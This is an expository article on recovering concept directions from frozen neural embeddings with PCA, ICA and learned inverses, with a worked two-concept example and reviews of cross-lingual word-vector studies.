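# Finding concept directions in frozen neural embeddings with PCA, ICA and learned inverses

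## Embeddings, directions and the three ways of finding them

A neural network turns each input, such as a word, a photograph or a page of text, into a list of numbers called a vector, from which it computes its output. This vector is the input's embedding, and it is usually several hundred or several thousand numbers long. Large networks produce a new vector at each layer, and researchers often call the vectors of the inner layers activations. People can seldom interpret the individual numbers, but inputs with related meanings tend to have vectors that lie close together. Some directions in the space of these vectors also seem to correspond to properties that a person could name, such as the gender of a noun or the mood of a film review.

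Finding such directions is one way to learn what a network has picked up in training, and sometimes to change how it behaves. The work usually starts from a frozen model, which is a trained network whose weights are kept fixed. The researcher runs many inputs through it, stores the embeddings and analyses them as ordinary data. If the inputs are labelled, for example as friendly or hostile reviews, it is fairly easy to fit a direction that separates the two groups. Without labels, the researcher doesn't have to choose the concepts in advance, but a direction found this way may not mean anything, so it is called a candidate direction until someone has tested it.

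Three methods work without labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by how widely the embeddings spread along them. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions along which the embeddings' distribution is far from a bell curve. A learned inverse is a second network trained to recover a map's inputs from its outputs, so a researcher can move along a direction and see what changes.

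### Why concepts might lie along directions

The best-known early evidence comes from word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". If that holds generally, adding one fixed vector to the vector for any male word gives roughly the vector for its female counterpart. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea from word pairs to concepts in general. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a compact version, in which a network's hidden state h is a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept the state encodes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

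One argument for the hypothesis comes from how a language model predicts the next word. The model takes the inner product of its final embedding with a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary, then converts the results into probabilities. A property that affects the choice of word must therefore act through these inner products, and so along directions. The theoretical work that Lee and colleagues review also shows that the standard training objective favours linear structure in the last layer. That work does not cover the earlier layers, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, and nobody has yet explained why.

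The strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses corresponds to a direction, is false. Several studies have found that language models arrange the days of the week around a circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) fed the language model Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in the day, colour, temperature or age they mentioned. When plotted, the activations formed smooth curves and curved surfaces. The researchers then moved activations step by step from the average position of one value to that of the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's next words shifted smoothly. The output therefore depends on where the activation lies along the curve, so the curve is more than an accident of plotting.

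The weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts correspond to directions, is hard to doubt and nearly as hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues would replace it with claims about one feature at a time, each specifying the model, layer, feature and data. Their examples show how much results depend on these choices. GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the king-and-queen style analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. The board state could be read linearly from a network trained on the board game Othello, but in categories that researchers had not considered at first. Linear classifiers distinguished white stones from black with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

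Linear methods can still help find some curved concepts. A circle lies in a plane, and PCA can find that plane even though neither axis within it means anything alone. Because a plane is as much a linear object as a line, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) separates whether a feature is linear from how many dimensions it has. In practice, a single direction may be one coordinate of a larger shape.

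### Two concepts in a plane

We can work through the methods by hand in a small artificial example. Suppose that embeddings have only two dimensions and carry two concepts, sentiment and formality. Sentiment, s₁, is 0 (neutral) with probability 0.9, and +√10 or −√10 (about ±3.16) with probability 0.05 each. Formality, s₂, has the same distribution and is independent of s₁. Statisticians call such hidden quantities sources.

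Each source has mean 0, variance 0.1 × 10 = 1 and excess kurtosis 0.1 × 100 − 3 = 7. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, excess kurtosis is the average fourth power minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian (bell curve) and large for a variable that is usually near zero but occasionally far from it.

Sentiment enters the embedding along a₁ = (1, 0) and formality along a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), so that

x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂.

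Both vectors have length 1, and the angle between them is about 53 degrees. Of all inputs, 81% land on the origin, 9% on the line through a₁ and 9% on the line through a₂. The remaining 1%, in which both concepts are active, lie off both lines. When plotted, the points form a slanted cross, and the two concept directions are easy to see. We can't inspect a 768-dimensional space by eye, so a method has to recover a₁ and a₂ from the values of x alone.

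### Principal components

Karl Pearson described PCA in 1901. It begins by subtracting the mean μ from every embedding and computing the covariance matrix,

Σ = (1/(n − 1)) · sum over k of (xₖ − μ)(xₖ − μ)ᵀ.

The variance of the data along a vector v of length 1 is vᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance matrix. Maximising this variance while holding the length of v at 1 gives the condition Σv = λv, so v is an eigenvector of Σ and its eigenvalue λ is the variance along it. The first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The next is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, start instead from the flat subspace that approximates the data with the least squared error, and show that the same eigenvectors span it. PCA therefore compresses embeddings well, but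 it does not give the individual axes a meaning.

In the example, the covariance matrix has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4. The eigenvector for 1.6 points along a₁ + a₂, the direction (2, 1), and the eigenvector for 0.4 points along a₁ − a₂, the direction (1, −2). Scores on the leading component are proportional to s₁ + s₂, and scores on the other to s₁ − s₂. Neither component is a concept. A researcher who treated the leading component as one would wrongly report that these embeddings mainly record how positive-and-formal a text is. Apart from the neutral texts at the origin, only one input in two hundred lies on the leading axis.

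PCA fails to recover a₁ and a₂ partly because they are not perpendicular, and principal axes always are. But it could fail even if the concepts were perpendicular. If formality ran along (0, 1), the covariance matrix would be the identity, so the variance would be the same in every direction and any pair of perpendicular axes would satisfy the eigenvector equation. Whenever two eigenvalues are equal, PCA cannot determine the axes in their plane, and when they are nearly equal, the axes it finds depend on sampling noise.

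PCA software returns a ranked list of directions even when the data have no preferred direction. Bandeira and colleagues drew 1,000 points from a 500-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, so the true eigenvalues were all 1. Under the theory they present, the sample eigenvalues should spread from roughly 0.09 to 2.9, and the simulated ones followed that distribution. Someone who saw only the ranked eigenvalues could easily infer structure that isn't there.

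PCA also depends on the units of the coordinates, or, as Yao and colleagues put it, on a choice of inner product. Suppose we double the second coordinate of every embedding in the example and halve the next layer's weights on that coordinate. The network computes exactly what it did before, but the leading principal component changes direction, and formality accounts for 92% of the variance of its scores instead of half.

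### Whitening, and the rotation it leaves open

Whitening removes the dependence on units. One rotates the centred data onto the principal axes and divides each score by its standard deviation. The new coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. In the example they are

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and z₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

The arms of the cross are now perpendicular to each other, but they stand at 45 degrees to the axes.

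Hyvärinen (2013) stresses in *Independent component analysis* that any rotation of white data is also white. If z is white and U is a rotation, the covariance of Uz is UIUᵀ, which is the identity. Means and covariances therefore can't show which axes to prefer once the data are white. In two dimensions, one angle remains to be found. In n dimensions, n(n − 1)/2 numbers remain, a little under half of the n² entries of an arbitrary matrix. For 768-dimensional embeddings, that is 294,528 unknowns out of 589,824. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) remark in *Independent Component Analysis* that whitening solves half of the problem.

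ICA can solve the other half of the problem. Its model is x = As, where the columns of the matrix A are the unknown vectors a₁, a₂, … and s contains the unknown sources. It assumes that the sources are independent and that at most one of them is Gaussian. The second assumption is needed because independent Gaussians of equal variance form a round cloud, so no rotation of it stands out. By the central limit theorem, sums of independent variables tend towards a Gaussian. Scores along an axis that points in the wrong direction mix several sources, and a mixture is usually closer to Gaussian than its ingredients are. ICA therefore turns the axis until its scores are as far from Gaussian as possible, when they should reflect a single source. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) explains that PCA uses only means and covariances, while ICA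 also uses skewness, kurtosis and higher moments.

With kurtosis as the measure the argument becomes exact. For independent sources of variance 1,

kurt(αs₁ + βs₂) = α⁴ kurt(s₁) + β⁴ kurt(s₂).

An axis in the whitened plane at an angle θ from the sentiment arm therefore has an excess kurtosis of 7(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). This equals 7 at 0 and 90 degrees, on the arms of the cross. It falls to its minimum of 3.5 at 45 degrees, where the whitened principal axes lie, so PCA's axes are the worst in the plane by this measure.

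In two dimensions the contrast is mild, since a random axis averages 5.25. The contrast grows quickly with dimension. With d independent sources of this kind, a random axis averages 21/(d + 2), which is about 0.03 for 768 sources, compared with 7 for the right axis.

Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that useful directions are selective. A property such as "this text concerns shipping" is absent from most inputs and strongly present in a few, so its distribution is non-Gaussian, with high kurtosis. This is a reason to try ICA, but it is far from a guarantee that ICA will find concepts. A concept that varies smoothly over all inputs may look quite Gaussian, and an axis can be non-Gaussian because of a handful of odd inputs.

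### How FastICA finds the rotation

FastICA, the most widely used algorithm, works on whitened data z. It needs a function g, for which the hyperbolic tangent is a common choice. To find one component, it proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a random vector w of length 1.
2. Compute w⁺ = E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)] w, where E stands for the average over all the embeddings and g′ is the derivative of g.
3. Divide w⁺ by its length, and take the result as the new w.
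4. If the old and the new w do not yet point along the same line, go back to step 2.

Hyvärinen and Oja derive step 2 as an approximate form of Newton's method. Let G be the function whose derivative is g. The average of G(wᵀz) measures how non-Gaussian the scores are, and when the length of w is fixed, its optima satisfy E[z g(wᵀz)] = βw for some number β. Newton's method would require inverting the matrix E[zzᵀ g′(wᵀz)] − βI at each step. Because the data are white, the average of zzᵀ is the identity, so the first term can reasonably be approximated by E[g′(wᵀz)] I. Inverting the matrix then only requires dividing by a number, and simplifying the result gives the formula in step 2.

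Convergence can be fast, as the example shows with g(u) = u³, which corresponds to kurtosis. If c₁ and c₂ are the components of w along the sentiment and formality arms, the update gives 7c₁³ and 7c₂³, so each step cubes the ratio c₂/c₁. A starting ratio of 0.9, which puts w only three degrees from a principal axis, becomes 0.73, 0.39, 0.058 and then 0.0002. After these four steps, w is within about a hundredth of a degree of the sentiment arm. A start at exactly 45 degrees would never move, because the ratio is 1 and 1 cubed is 1, but a random start will almost never hit that angle.

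To find further components, the algorithm runs again and, after each step, subtracts from w its projections onto the vectors already found. Another version updates all the vectors together and makes them perpendicular to one another after each round, so that no component has priority.

The cube is easy to work with by hand, but outliers in real data can distort the result. If 999 scores follow a standard Gaussian and one faulty measurement is 10, the sample's excess kurtosis is nearly 8, higher than that of a genuine source in the example. The hyperbolic tangent levels off for large values, which limits the effect of a single outlier.

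No version of ICA can determine the scale, sign or order of the sources. Doubling a source and halving its vector in A leaves x unchanged, so the scale is arbitrary, and researchers normally set each source's variance to 1. The sign is arbitrary too, so a sentiment component may represent negative sentiment as readily as positive. Unlike principal components, the components have no order of importance.

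### Reading and writing

So far we have used "direction" for both reading and writing a concept, which generally need different vectors. Reading a concept means computing from an embedding how strongly the concept is present, and writing it means adding a vector to the embedding that raises the concept's score by one unit without changing the other scores.

In the example, the writing direction for sentiment is a₁ = (1, 0) by construction. It is a poor reading direction because its inner product with x is s₁ + 0.6s₂, so a formal text would appear to have positive sentiment. The correct reading direction must be perpendicular to a₂, so that formality does not affect the reading, and must have an inner product of 1 with a₁. The only vector that meets both conditions is (1, −0.75). For formality, the writing direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the reading direction is (0, 1.25).

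| Vector used for reading | Resulting score | Variance | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading principal axis, along (2, 1) | 0.89 (s₁ + s₂) | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Other principal axis, along (1, −2) | 0.45 (s₁ − s₂) | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Reading direction for sentiment, (1, −0.75) | s₁ | 1 | 7 |
| Reading direction for formality, (0, 1.25) | s₂ | 1 | 7 |

(The kurtosis figures refer to the scores after rescaling to variance 1.)

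ICA gives both reading and writing directions. If K is the whitening matrix and W the rotation, the reading directions are the rows of R = WK, and the writing directions are the columns of R's inverse. When there are fewer components than dimensions, the pseudoinverse replaces the inverse. Liu and Han call R the reading map and its inverse or pseudoinverse the writing map.

Given only a reading direction w, one can estimate the matching writing direction by dividing the covariance between x and the score wᵀx by the variance of that score. In the example, the formula multiplies the covariance matrix by w = (1, −0.75) and returns exactly (1, 0). *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) uses this formula for image networks and explains why both directions are useful. For example, one can use the reading direction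 to find where a photograph shows sky, and the writing direction to find how the network's output would change if there were more of it.

Reading and writing directions are easy to confuse because both are lists of numbers of the same length, but Yao and colleagues point out that they transform differently when the coordinates change. If every embedding x becomes Ax, a writing direction v becomes Av, whereas a reading direction w becomes the inverse transpose of A times w. In the example, doubling the second coordinate leaves the writing direction for sentiment at (1, 0) but changes the reading direction to (1, −0.375). The two kinds of direction coincide only in special cases, such as when the writing directions are perpendicular and of length 1. Yao and colleagues found published work that adds a linear classifier's weights, which are a reading direction, to activations as if they were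 a writing direction.

### Learned inverses

A linear projection gives each input only a score. To guess what the score measures, a researcher sorts the inputs by score and inspects those at the top, which may share many properties besides the concept.

One kind of learned inverse maps embeddings back to inputs. The researcher trains a second network, a decoder, to reproduce each image in a large set from its embedding, while the first network stays frozen. The researcher can then take the embedding of one photograph, add a writing direction in small steps, and decode after each step. This traversal shows how the direction changes a single picture when the other component scores are held fixed, and it can produce pictures that no dataset contains.

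A change that appears during a traversal may come from the decoder rather than the embedding. An embedding discards much of its input, so very different images may have nearly the same embedding, and the decoder fills in the missing detail with whatever was common in its training data. Long steps are also risky because they lead into regions where the decoder has seen no examples. A partial safeguard is to pass the decoded image back through the frozen network and check that the new embedding is close to the one that was decoded.

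The other kind of learned inverse maps a code back to an embedding. A code is a shorter or otherwise simpler description of the embedding, such as its scores on ten principal components. PCA's inverse multiplies each score by its axis, adds the results, and adds the mean. No other linear method reconstructs embeddings better from the same number of scores. A trained decoder can also be nonlinear, which helps when a concept is curved. For example, if the days of the week lie on a circle at the points (cos θ, sin θ), a decoder that can compute sine and cosine can recover each day's point from θ alone. A linear inverse given one number can only produce points on a straight line, so PCA needs two scores to describe the day instead of the single angle θ.

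An inverse from code to embedding also lets a researcher measure how much information the code loses, by comparing the reconstruction with the original embedding. With it, the researcher can change one entry of the code, map the result back to a complete embedding, and run the rest of the frozen network on it. However, nonlinear codes that reconstruct the data equally well can differ in what their entries mean.

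All these methods are usually compared with the sparse autoencoder (SAE). As Bhalla and colleagues define it, an SAE multiplies an embedding x by a matrix W, sets negative results to zero to get a code z, and reconstructs the embedding as zD, where the rows of D, the dictionary, are vectors of length 1. Training adjusts W and D to reduce the squared error of the reconstruction while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each dictionary vector is a candidate direction for writing, and the matching column of W is used for reading. The dictionary usually has more entries than the embedding has dimensions, so an SAE can provide more directions than PCA or standard ICA, which find at most one per dimension. It also takes far more computation. Liu and Han report that Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for a family of Google's language models, took more than a fifth of the computation used to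 train GPT-3.

### Testing a candidate direction

All of these methods return directions whether or not there is anything to find, and people easily see a theme in any twenty examples. A candidate direction should therefore first do better than random directions on whatever measure is used to support it. For ICA, Hyvärinen proposes a baseline in which the rotation after whitening is completely random. He also recommends rerunning the algorithm from different starting points, on resampled data and on separate datasets, because FastICA can converge to a poor local optimum. He complains that scientists often report independent components without any validation.

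Baselines of this sort have weakened some earlier findings. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so near-perpendicular vectors for unrelated concepts in a language model do not by themselves show conceptual order. Researchers had taken them as a sign of it before later work, which Lee and colleagues recount, pointed out the problem.

A candidate direction must also have a label that predicts which new inputs will score high and which low. A label chosen after reading the direction's top examples is a guess, so it should be tested on inputs that weren't used to fit or name the direction, preferably from more than one source, given GloVe's results on the larger set of analogies.

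Successfully predicting a concept from an embedding shows that the embedding contains the concept, but finding out whether the network uses it requires an intervention. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) includes an interventional definition, in which adding a multiple of the concept's vector to the embedding must raise the probability that the attribute is present. A vector that also changes several unrelated properties has not isolated a concept. The test should include random directions too, because a large enough change in almost any direction will alter the network's output. Doumanoglou and colleagues count a direction as influential only if the network is significantly more sensitive to it than to random ones.

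Even then, the result depends on adding the right vector. Suppose that the next layer in the two-concept example computes only 1.25x₂, which is formality. The network then does not use sentiment, although sentiment can be read perfectly from the embedding. Adding the writing direction (1, 0) correctly leaves the output unchanged. Adding the reading direction (1, −0.75) instead lowers the output by 0.94, which would lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the network relies on sentiment.

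## Word vectors in seven languages: independent components against principal components

Models such as word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector, usually of 300 numbers, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. Researchers have run both PCA and ICA on the vectors for whole vocabularies.

### What principal components find in word vectors

PCA can give a clear concept direction if the researcher first chooses data in which little else varies. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) looked for a gender direction in word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The difference between a single pair of words, such as "she" and "he", is a noisy estimate of this direction, partly because words have several uses ("man" is also a verb and an exclamation). To test individual pairs, the team asked people to list words that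 are gendered by definition, then classified each word by which member of the pair it was closer to. This classified 92% of the words correctly with "she" and "he", but only 75% with "Mary" and "John".

They therefore ran PCA on the difference vectors of ten such pairs. One component explained most of the variance, whereas for sets of ten random vectors the variance declined gradually from the first component to the last. So the ten pairs share a direction, but PCA did not discover gender on its own, because the researchers had chosen the pairs to represent it.

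In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) ran PCA on whole vocabularies. After centring, roughly ten of the 300 components carried far more variance than the rest, and a word's scores on the top two depended heavily on how common the word was. Frequency is an identifiable property, but few people would call it part of a word's meaning.

Mu and Viswanath proposed deleting the mean and the leading principal components from word vectors, about one component for every hundred dimensions, whereas the usual practice with PCA is to keep the leading components and drop the weakest. On one test of sorting concepts into categories, deletion raised word2vec's accuracy from 72.0% to 81.7%. Most other gains were smaller, and GloVe did not change on two of the three categorisation tests and got slightly worse on one of seven tests that compare similarity scores with human ratings. Still, the vectors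 generally improved without their directions of greatest variance, so ranking directions by variance, as PCA does, suits them poorly.

### Early uses of ICA on words

In *WordICA*, Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen (2010) applied ICA to word counts before word2vec existed. For 10,000 common words in a collection of books, they counted how often each of 1,000 context words came immediately before or after. They compared ICA with singular value decomposition, the computation behind PCA, and judged both against word classes from a hand-tagged corpus. ICA gave distinct features that reflected linguistic categories, while those from the decomposition were hard to interpret. They point out that the two full sets of features contain the same information, because one is a rotation of the other. Any advantage of ICA must therefore show up in single features or small groups of them.

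In *Independent Components of Word Embeddings Represent Semantic Features*, Musil and Mareček (2022) applied ICA to neural embeddings. They trained 512-dimensional word2vec vectors on news text, and an annotator read the top words at both ends of every component. The annotator found a meaning at one end of 378 components, at both ends of 15 and at neither end of 119. Of the 378, 35 concerned sport, 28 concerned numbers and 26 concerned countries, much as one would expect from newspapers. The one-sided components fit Liu and Han's idea that useful directions are selective.

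A reader looking for a theme can find one in almost any list of words, so Musil and Mareček also used a word-intruder test. An annotator sees five words, four from the top of one component and one from the top of another, and picks the odd one out. The annotator succeeded on 475 of the 1,024 ends of the ICA components (46%), compared with 369 (36%) for the original word2vec coordinates. Guessing would give about 205. Only 408 of the ICA ends had a meaning to find according to the earlier annotation, so even an annotator who got all of those right and guessed on the others would have scored only about 531.

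Components that the annotator could interpret usually reappeared when the algorithm started from different random values, while most of the others did not. Multiplying a word's scores on two interpretable components picked out words related to both. In vectors trained on fiction, the words with the highest product for "sound" and "animals" included "growl", "barking" and "purr", while those for "sound" and "church" included "bells" and "chanting".

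### Splitting a word into a few axes

Yamagiwa and colleagues began with a similar experiment on English. They trained 300-dimensional vectors on 17 million words of text with skip-gram, one of the two word2vec methods, and fitted ICA to the vectors. They flipped each axis where necessary so that its longer tail was positive, and labelled it with its highest-scoring word. "Ferrari" has high scores on the axes [cars] and [italian], and "kurosawa" on [film] and [japanese]. Some combinations are empty, such as [dishes] and [cars], where no word has high scores on both.

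These sums are easy to overinterpret. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) gives the scores for some GloVe vectors after rescaling each to length 1. "Ultraviolet" scores 0.535 on [spectrum], 0.265 on [chemistry] and 0.220 on [space], and no other axis passes the paper's test of statistical significance. The squares of these scores sum to about 0.40, so about 60% of the vector's squared length is spread over the other 297 axes. For "light", the second- and third-highest axes are [function words] and [boxing].

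Splitting word vectors into independent components helps explain why two words are similar. Cosine similarity, the usual measure, is the sum over all axes of the products of the two words' scores. For "ultraviolet" and "light" it is 0.485, and the [spectrum] axis contributes 0.296 of that. Principal components give the same total, but from many small products that have no clear interpretation.

To compare methods, Yamagiwa and colleagues automated the intruder test. For each axis, they took the top five words and an intruder that scored low on that axis but high on another. They divided the average distance from the intruder to the five words by the average distance among the five, and averaged this ratio over all axes. A score of 1 means the intruder is, on average, as far from the top words as they are from one another.

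They compared ICA with PCA, ZCA whitening and varimax, three other ways of choosing axes for whitened data. ZCA whitening changes the original vectors as little as possible, and varimax is an older rotation method designed to concentrate each word's scores on a few axes. All four sets of coordinates are rotations of one another, so distances between words are identical and only the top words on each axis differ. The team also set all but each word's largest scores to zero and measured how well the vectors still solved analogies.

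| Axes | Intruder score | Analogies, 1 score kept | 10 kept | 100 kept | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZCA | 1.04 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| PCA | 1.13 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Varimax | 1.26 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ICA | 1.57 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

(The analogy columns give the average share of analogies for which the right word was among the ten best answers.)

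With ten scores per word, ICA keeps about two thirds of the full performance and PCA about a quarter. The difference is almost gone with a hundred scores and must vanish with all 300, because rotation does not affect the answers. The intruder score is weaker evidence because it measures only whether the top words lie close together in the embedding, not whether a person sees what they share. Its result still agrees in direction with Musil and Mareček's human test.

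Information about word frequency remains in the vectors after ICA. Yamagiwa and colleagues saw no pronounced frequency bias in their ICA axes. But *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) later reported one axis that closely tracked frequency in vectors trained on the same text. Its top words included "and", "was" and "in". ICA seems to have gathered much of the frequency information on that axis, where a researcher can recognise it and set it aside.

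### Matching axes between languages and models

The main experiment used fastText, a public collection of word vectors trained separately on text in 157 languages. Yamagiwa and colleagues chose English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, with 300 dimensions and 50,000 words each. They fitted ICA to each language without reference to the others. Since independent components come in no particular order, they then had to find out which Spanish axis, if any, corresponded to which English one. Their procedure, axis matching, works for any two models that have processed corresponding inputs:

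1. Collect pairs of corresponding inputs. For English and Spanish, these were 11,965 pairs of words from a bilingual dictionary.
2. Over these pairs, correlate the scores on every axis of one model with the scores on every axis of the other. Two sets of 300 axes give 90,000 correlations.
3. Match the two axes with the highest correlation and remove both from the list.
4. Repeat with the axes that remain.

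After matching, the ICA axes of English and Spanish correlated clearly with their partners and hardly at all with other axes. The axes that agreed best across the seven languages concerned first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants, and meals. With the same procedure, matched principal components correlated less strongly, and many unmatched pairs correlated too.

Every ICA axis in all seven languages had positive excess kurtosis. The median for each language ranged from 12 in Chinese to 30 in English, compared with an excess kurtosis of 7 for the sources in the earlier two-concept example. With 50,000 points in only 300 dimensions, ICA is unlikely to have produced such heavy tails from noise.

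Yamagiwa and colleagues next compared fastText with BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. They took 100,000 BERT embeddings of 768 dimensions from news sentences and paired each with the fastText vector of the same word. The ICA axes again matched well, while the principal axes matched poorly. On the ships-and-sea axis, BERT's embedding of "shore" scored high when the word meant the edge of the sea and close to zero in the phrase "shore up".

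Musil and Mareček, by contrast, averaged each BERT word piece's embeddings over all its occurrences and found that most of the resulting components grouped words that shared only a piece of spelling. Averaging may have removed the contextual information that Yamagiwa and colleagues kept. Their matching also favours meaningful axes, since it selected only 300 of BERT's 768, and many of the others could reflect spelling. Yamagiwa and colleagues' 2024 paper matched GloVe with BERT and three other language models and found more than 100 common axes with ICA, but no comparable set with PCA.

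Yamagiwa and colleagues ran 100,000 photographs, 100 from each of 1,000 classes, through five trained networks of different designs. They took embeddings from the second-to-last layer and matched the axes of four networks to those of the fifth, ViT-Base. They then linked ViT-Base to English fastText through the words in the class names. On one ICA axis, pictures of bottles and beer scored high in ViT-Base and three of the other networks, and the words "beer", "bottle" and "wine" scored high on the matching fastText axis. ViT-Base's training on captioned images might explain its agreement with word vectors, but ResMLP and Swin, two of the other networks, also agreed well with fastText.

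The image results also show why one should look at how strongly matched axes correlate, rather than simply count them. The procedure pairs axes whether or not they have anything in common. With PCA, it found partners in all four other networks for 292 ViT-Base axes, and with ICA for only 276, although the ICA partners resembled each other far more.

### Why ICA scores survive a linear change

Two networks may encode the same information in coordinates that differ by a rotation, a stretch or a shear. ICA scores do not depend on such differences because of whitening.

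Suppose that an invertible matrix T turns every centred embedding x into x′ = Tx. Let K be a matrix that whitens the original data and K′ one that whitens the changed data, so that

z = Kx and z′ = K′x′ = K′TK⁻¹z.

The whitened vectors are related by z′ = Qz, where Q = K′TK⁻¹. Since z has identity covariance, the covariance of z′ is QQᵀ. But z′ is also white, so QQᵀ is the identity, which makes Q a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. This is the only effect of T that remains after whitening, however much T distorted the original embeddings.

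ICA then searches all rotations of the whitened data for the most non-Gaussian scores. Rotating the data beforehand changes where the search starts but not which sets of scores it can reach, so the best set is the same apart from order and sign. This holds even if the sources are not independent, as long as a single set of axes is best and the algorithm finds it. FastICA is not guaranteed to find it.

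The reading directions change by the rule given earlier, and their change exactly cancels the change in the embeddings. If the original reading directions are the rows of R, the new scores are RT⁻¹Tx = Rx.

PCA has no such protection. The new covariance matrix is TΣTᵀ, whose eigenvectors generally have no simple relation to those of Σ. The exception that holds for all data is T = cQ, where c is a number and Q a rotation or reflection. The covariance is then c²QΣQᵀ, each eigenvector v becomes Qv, and the new score is

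(Qv)ᵀcQx = c vᵀx,

which is the old score multiplied by c. Under any other T the scores can change completely.

In the example with sentiment s₁ and formality s₂, doubling the second coordinate changes the leading principal score from 0.89s₁ + 0.89s₂ to about 0.48s₁ + 1.69s₂, but the ICA scores remain s₁ and s₂.

### The translation test

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this property by translating words from English into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Russian. Each method mapped an English word's vector into the target language's coordinates and chose the nearest of 50,000 words in that language as the translation. Nearness was measured by a version of cosine similarity that corrects for words that are close to many others. The test used 1,500 English words for each target language and scored only the nearest word.

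Two supervised methods, both fitted to known translations, served as references. Least squares learns an arbitrary matrix, and Procrustes learns the best rotation or reflection. For PCA and ICA, the researchers transformed each language separately and then only reordered the axes.

Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the test after multiplying each language's vectors by a different random matrix. Each matrix was the product of two square matrices of Gaussian random numbers with a diagonal matrix of random scales between them. The distortion was severe because square Gaussian matrices stretch some directions to nearly twice their length and almost flatten others, although the paper describes them as roughly orthogonal.

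| Method | fastText, original | fastText, distorted | MUSE, original | MUSE, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 84.72 | 55.28 | 78.91 | 51.44 |
| Procrustes | 84.95 | 18.72 | 78.41 | 20.19 |
| ICA | 19.48 | 18.60 | 43.27 | 43.31 |
| PCA | 0.92 | 0.64 | 2.13 | 0.40 |

(Percentage of words translated correctly, averaged over five languages. MUSE is a second collection of fastText vectors, already aligned across languages.)

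ICA's accuracy barely changed, as the derivation predicts. Procrustes's accuracy collapsed because no rotation can undo two different distortions. Least squares can undo them in principle, but it also lost accuracy, probably because the search for the nearest word depends on angles in the distorted space. PCA did far better than random guessing among 50,000 words, but it was useless for translation even before the distortion.

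The result supports the invariance of ICA much more strongly than it supports universal axes. On the original vectors, ICA translated 19% of words correctly and the supervised methods translated 85%, although Yamagiwa and colleagues describe their performance as comparable. ICA equals or beats Procrustes only after a distortion that Procrustes is not designed to handle, and least squares remains much more accurate than ICA throughout.

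The high score for Procrustes on the original vectors shows that a rotation can bring most of one language's vocabulary close to another's. Reordering the axes should have worked nearly as well if every English component closely matched a Spanish one, so many components evidently have no close match. Whitening makes the problem worse because it gives every axis the same variance, so axes that contain only noise count as much as meaningful ones.

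The random matrices destroyed the existing alignment of the MUSE vectors, and ICA still scored 43%. That alignment, which Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest as the explanation, therefore cannot account for the better result on MUSE. The two collections must differ in something that a linear change cannot remove, perhaps the text they were trained on.

ICA also had some supervision here. The algorithm saw one language at a time, but matching the axes across languages relied on thousands of known translations. Choosing an order for 300 axes allows far less freedom than fitting 90,000 matrix entries, but the procedure still does not show that one can translate between languages without a dictionary. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work compare the distributions of scores on the axes instead.

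### Which components recur

A high correlation between two axes means less if one of them disappears when the algorithm runs again, so Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, tested stability within each language before comparing languages. They used the same fastText vectors for English, Japanese and Chinese and ran ICA ten times on each. Icasso then grouped each language's 3,000 components into 300 clusters by the absolute correlation of their scores. A cluster's quality is the average similarity among its members minus their average similarity to all other components, so a component that returns almost unchanged in every run gets a value near 1.

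Only 118 clusters in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese scored above 0.8, so more than half of the 300 components in each language did not recur reliably by this standard. Musil and Mareček's results were more favourable. Their annotator could interpret 77% of components, most of them stable. The studies used different vectors and different criteria, and nobody has established which difference explains the gap.

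Li and colleagues then took the centres of the 118 best clusters in each language, which for Japanese and Chinese included some below the threshold. They used dictionary pairs to test whether components from different languages were statistically related, correcting for multiple comparisons. They found 47 groups containing 120 of the 354 components. Twenty-six groups included all three languages, with themes such as religion, film, mathematics and the army. This is good evidence for a few dozen shared components, but 26 is less than a tenth of the 300 axes each language started with.

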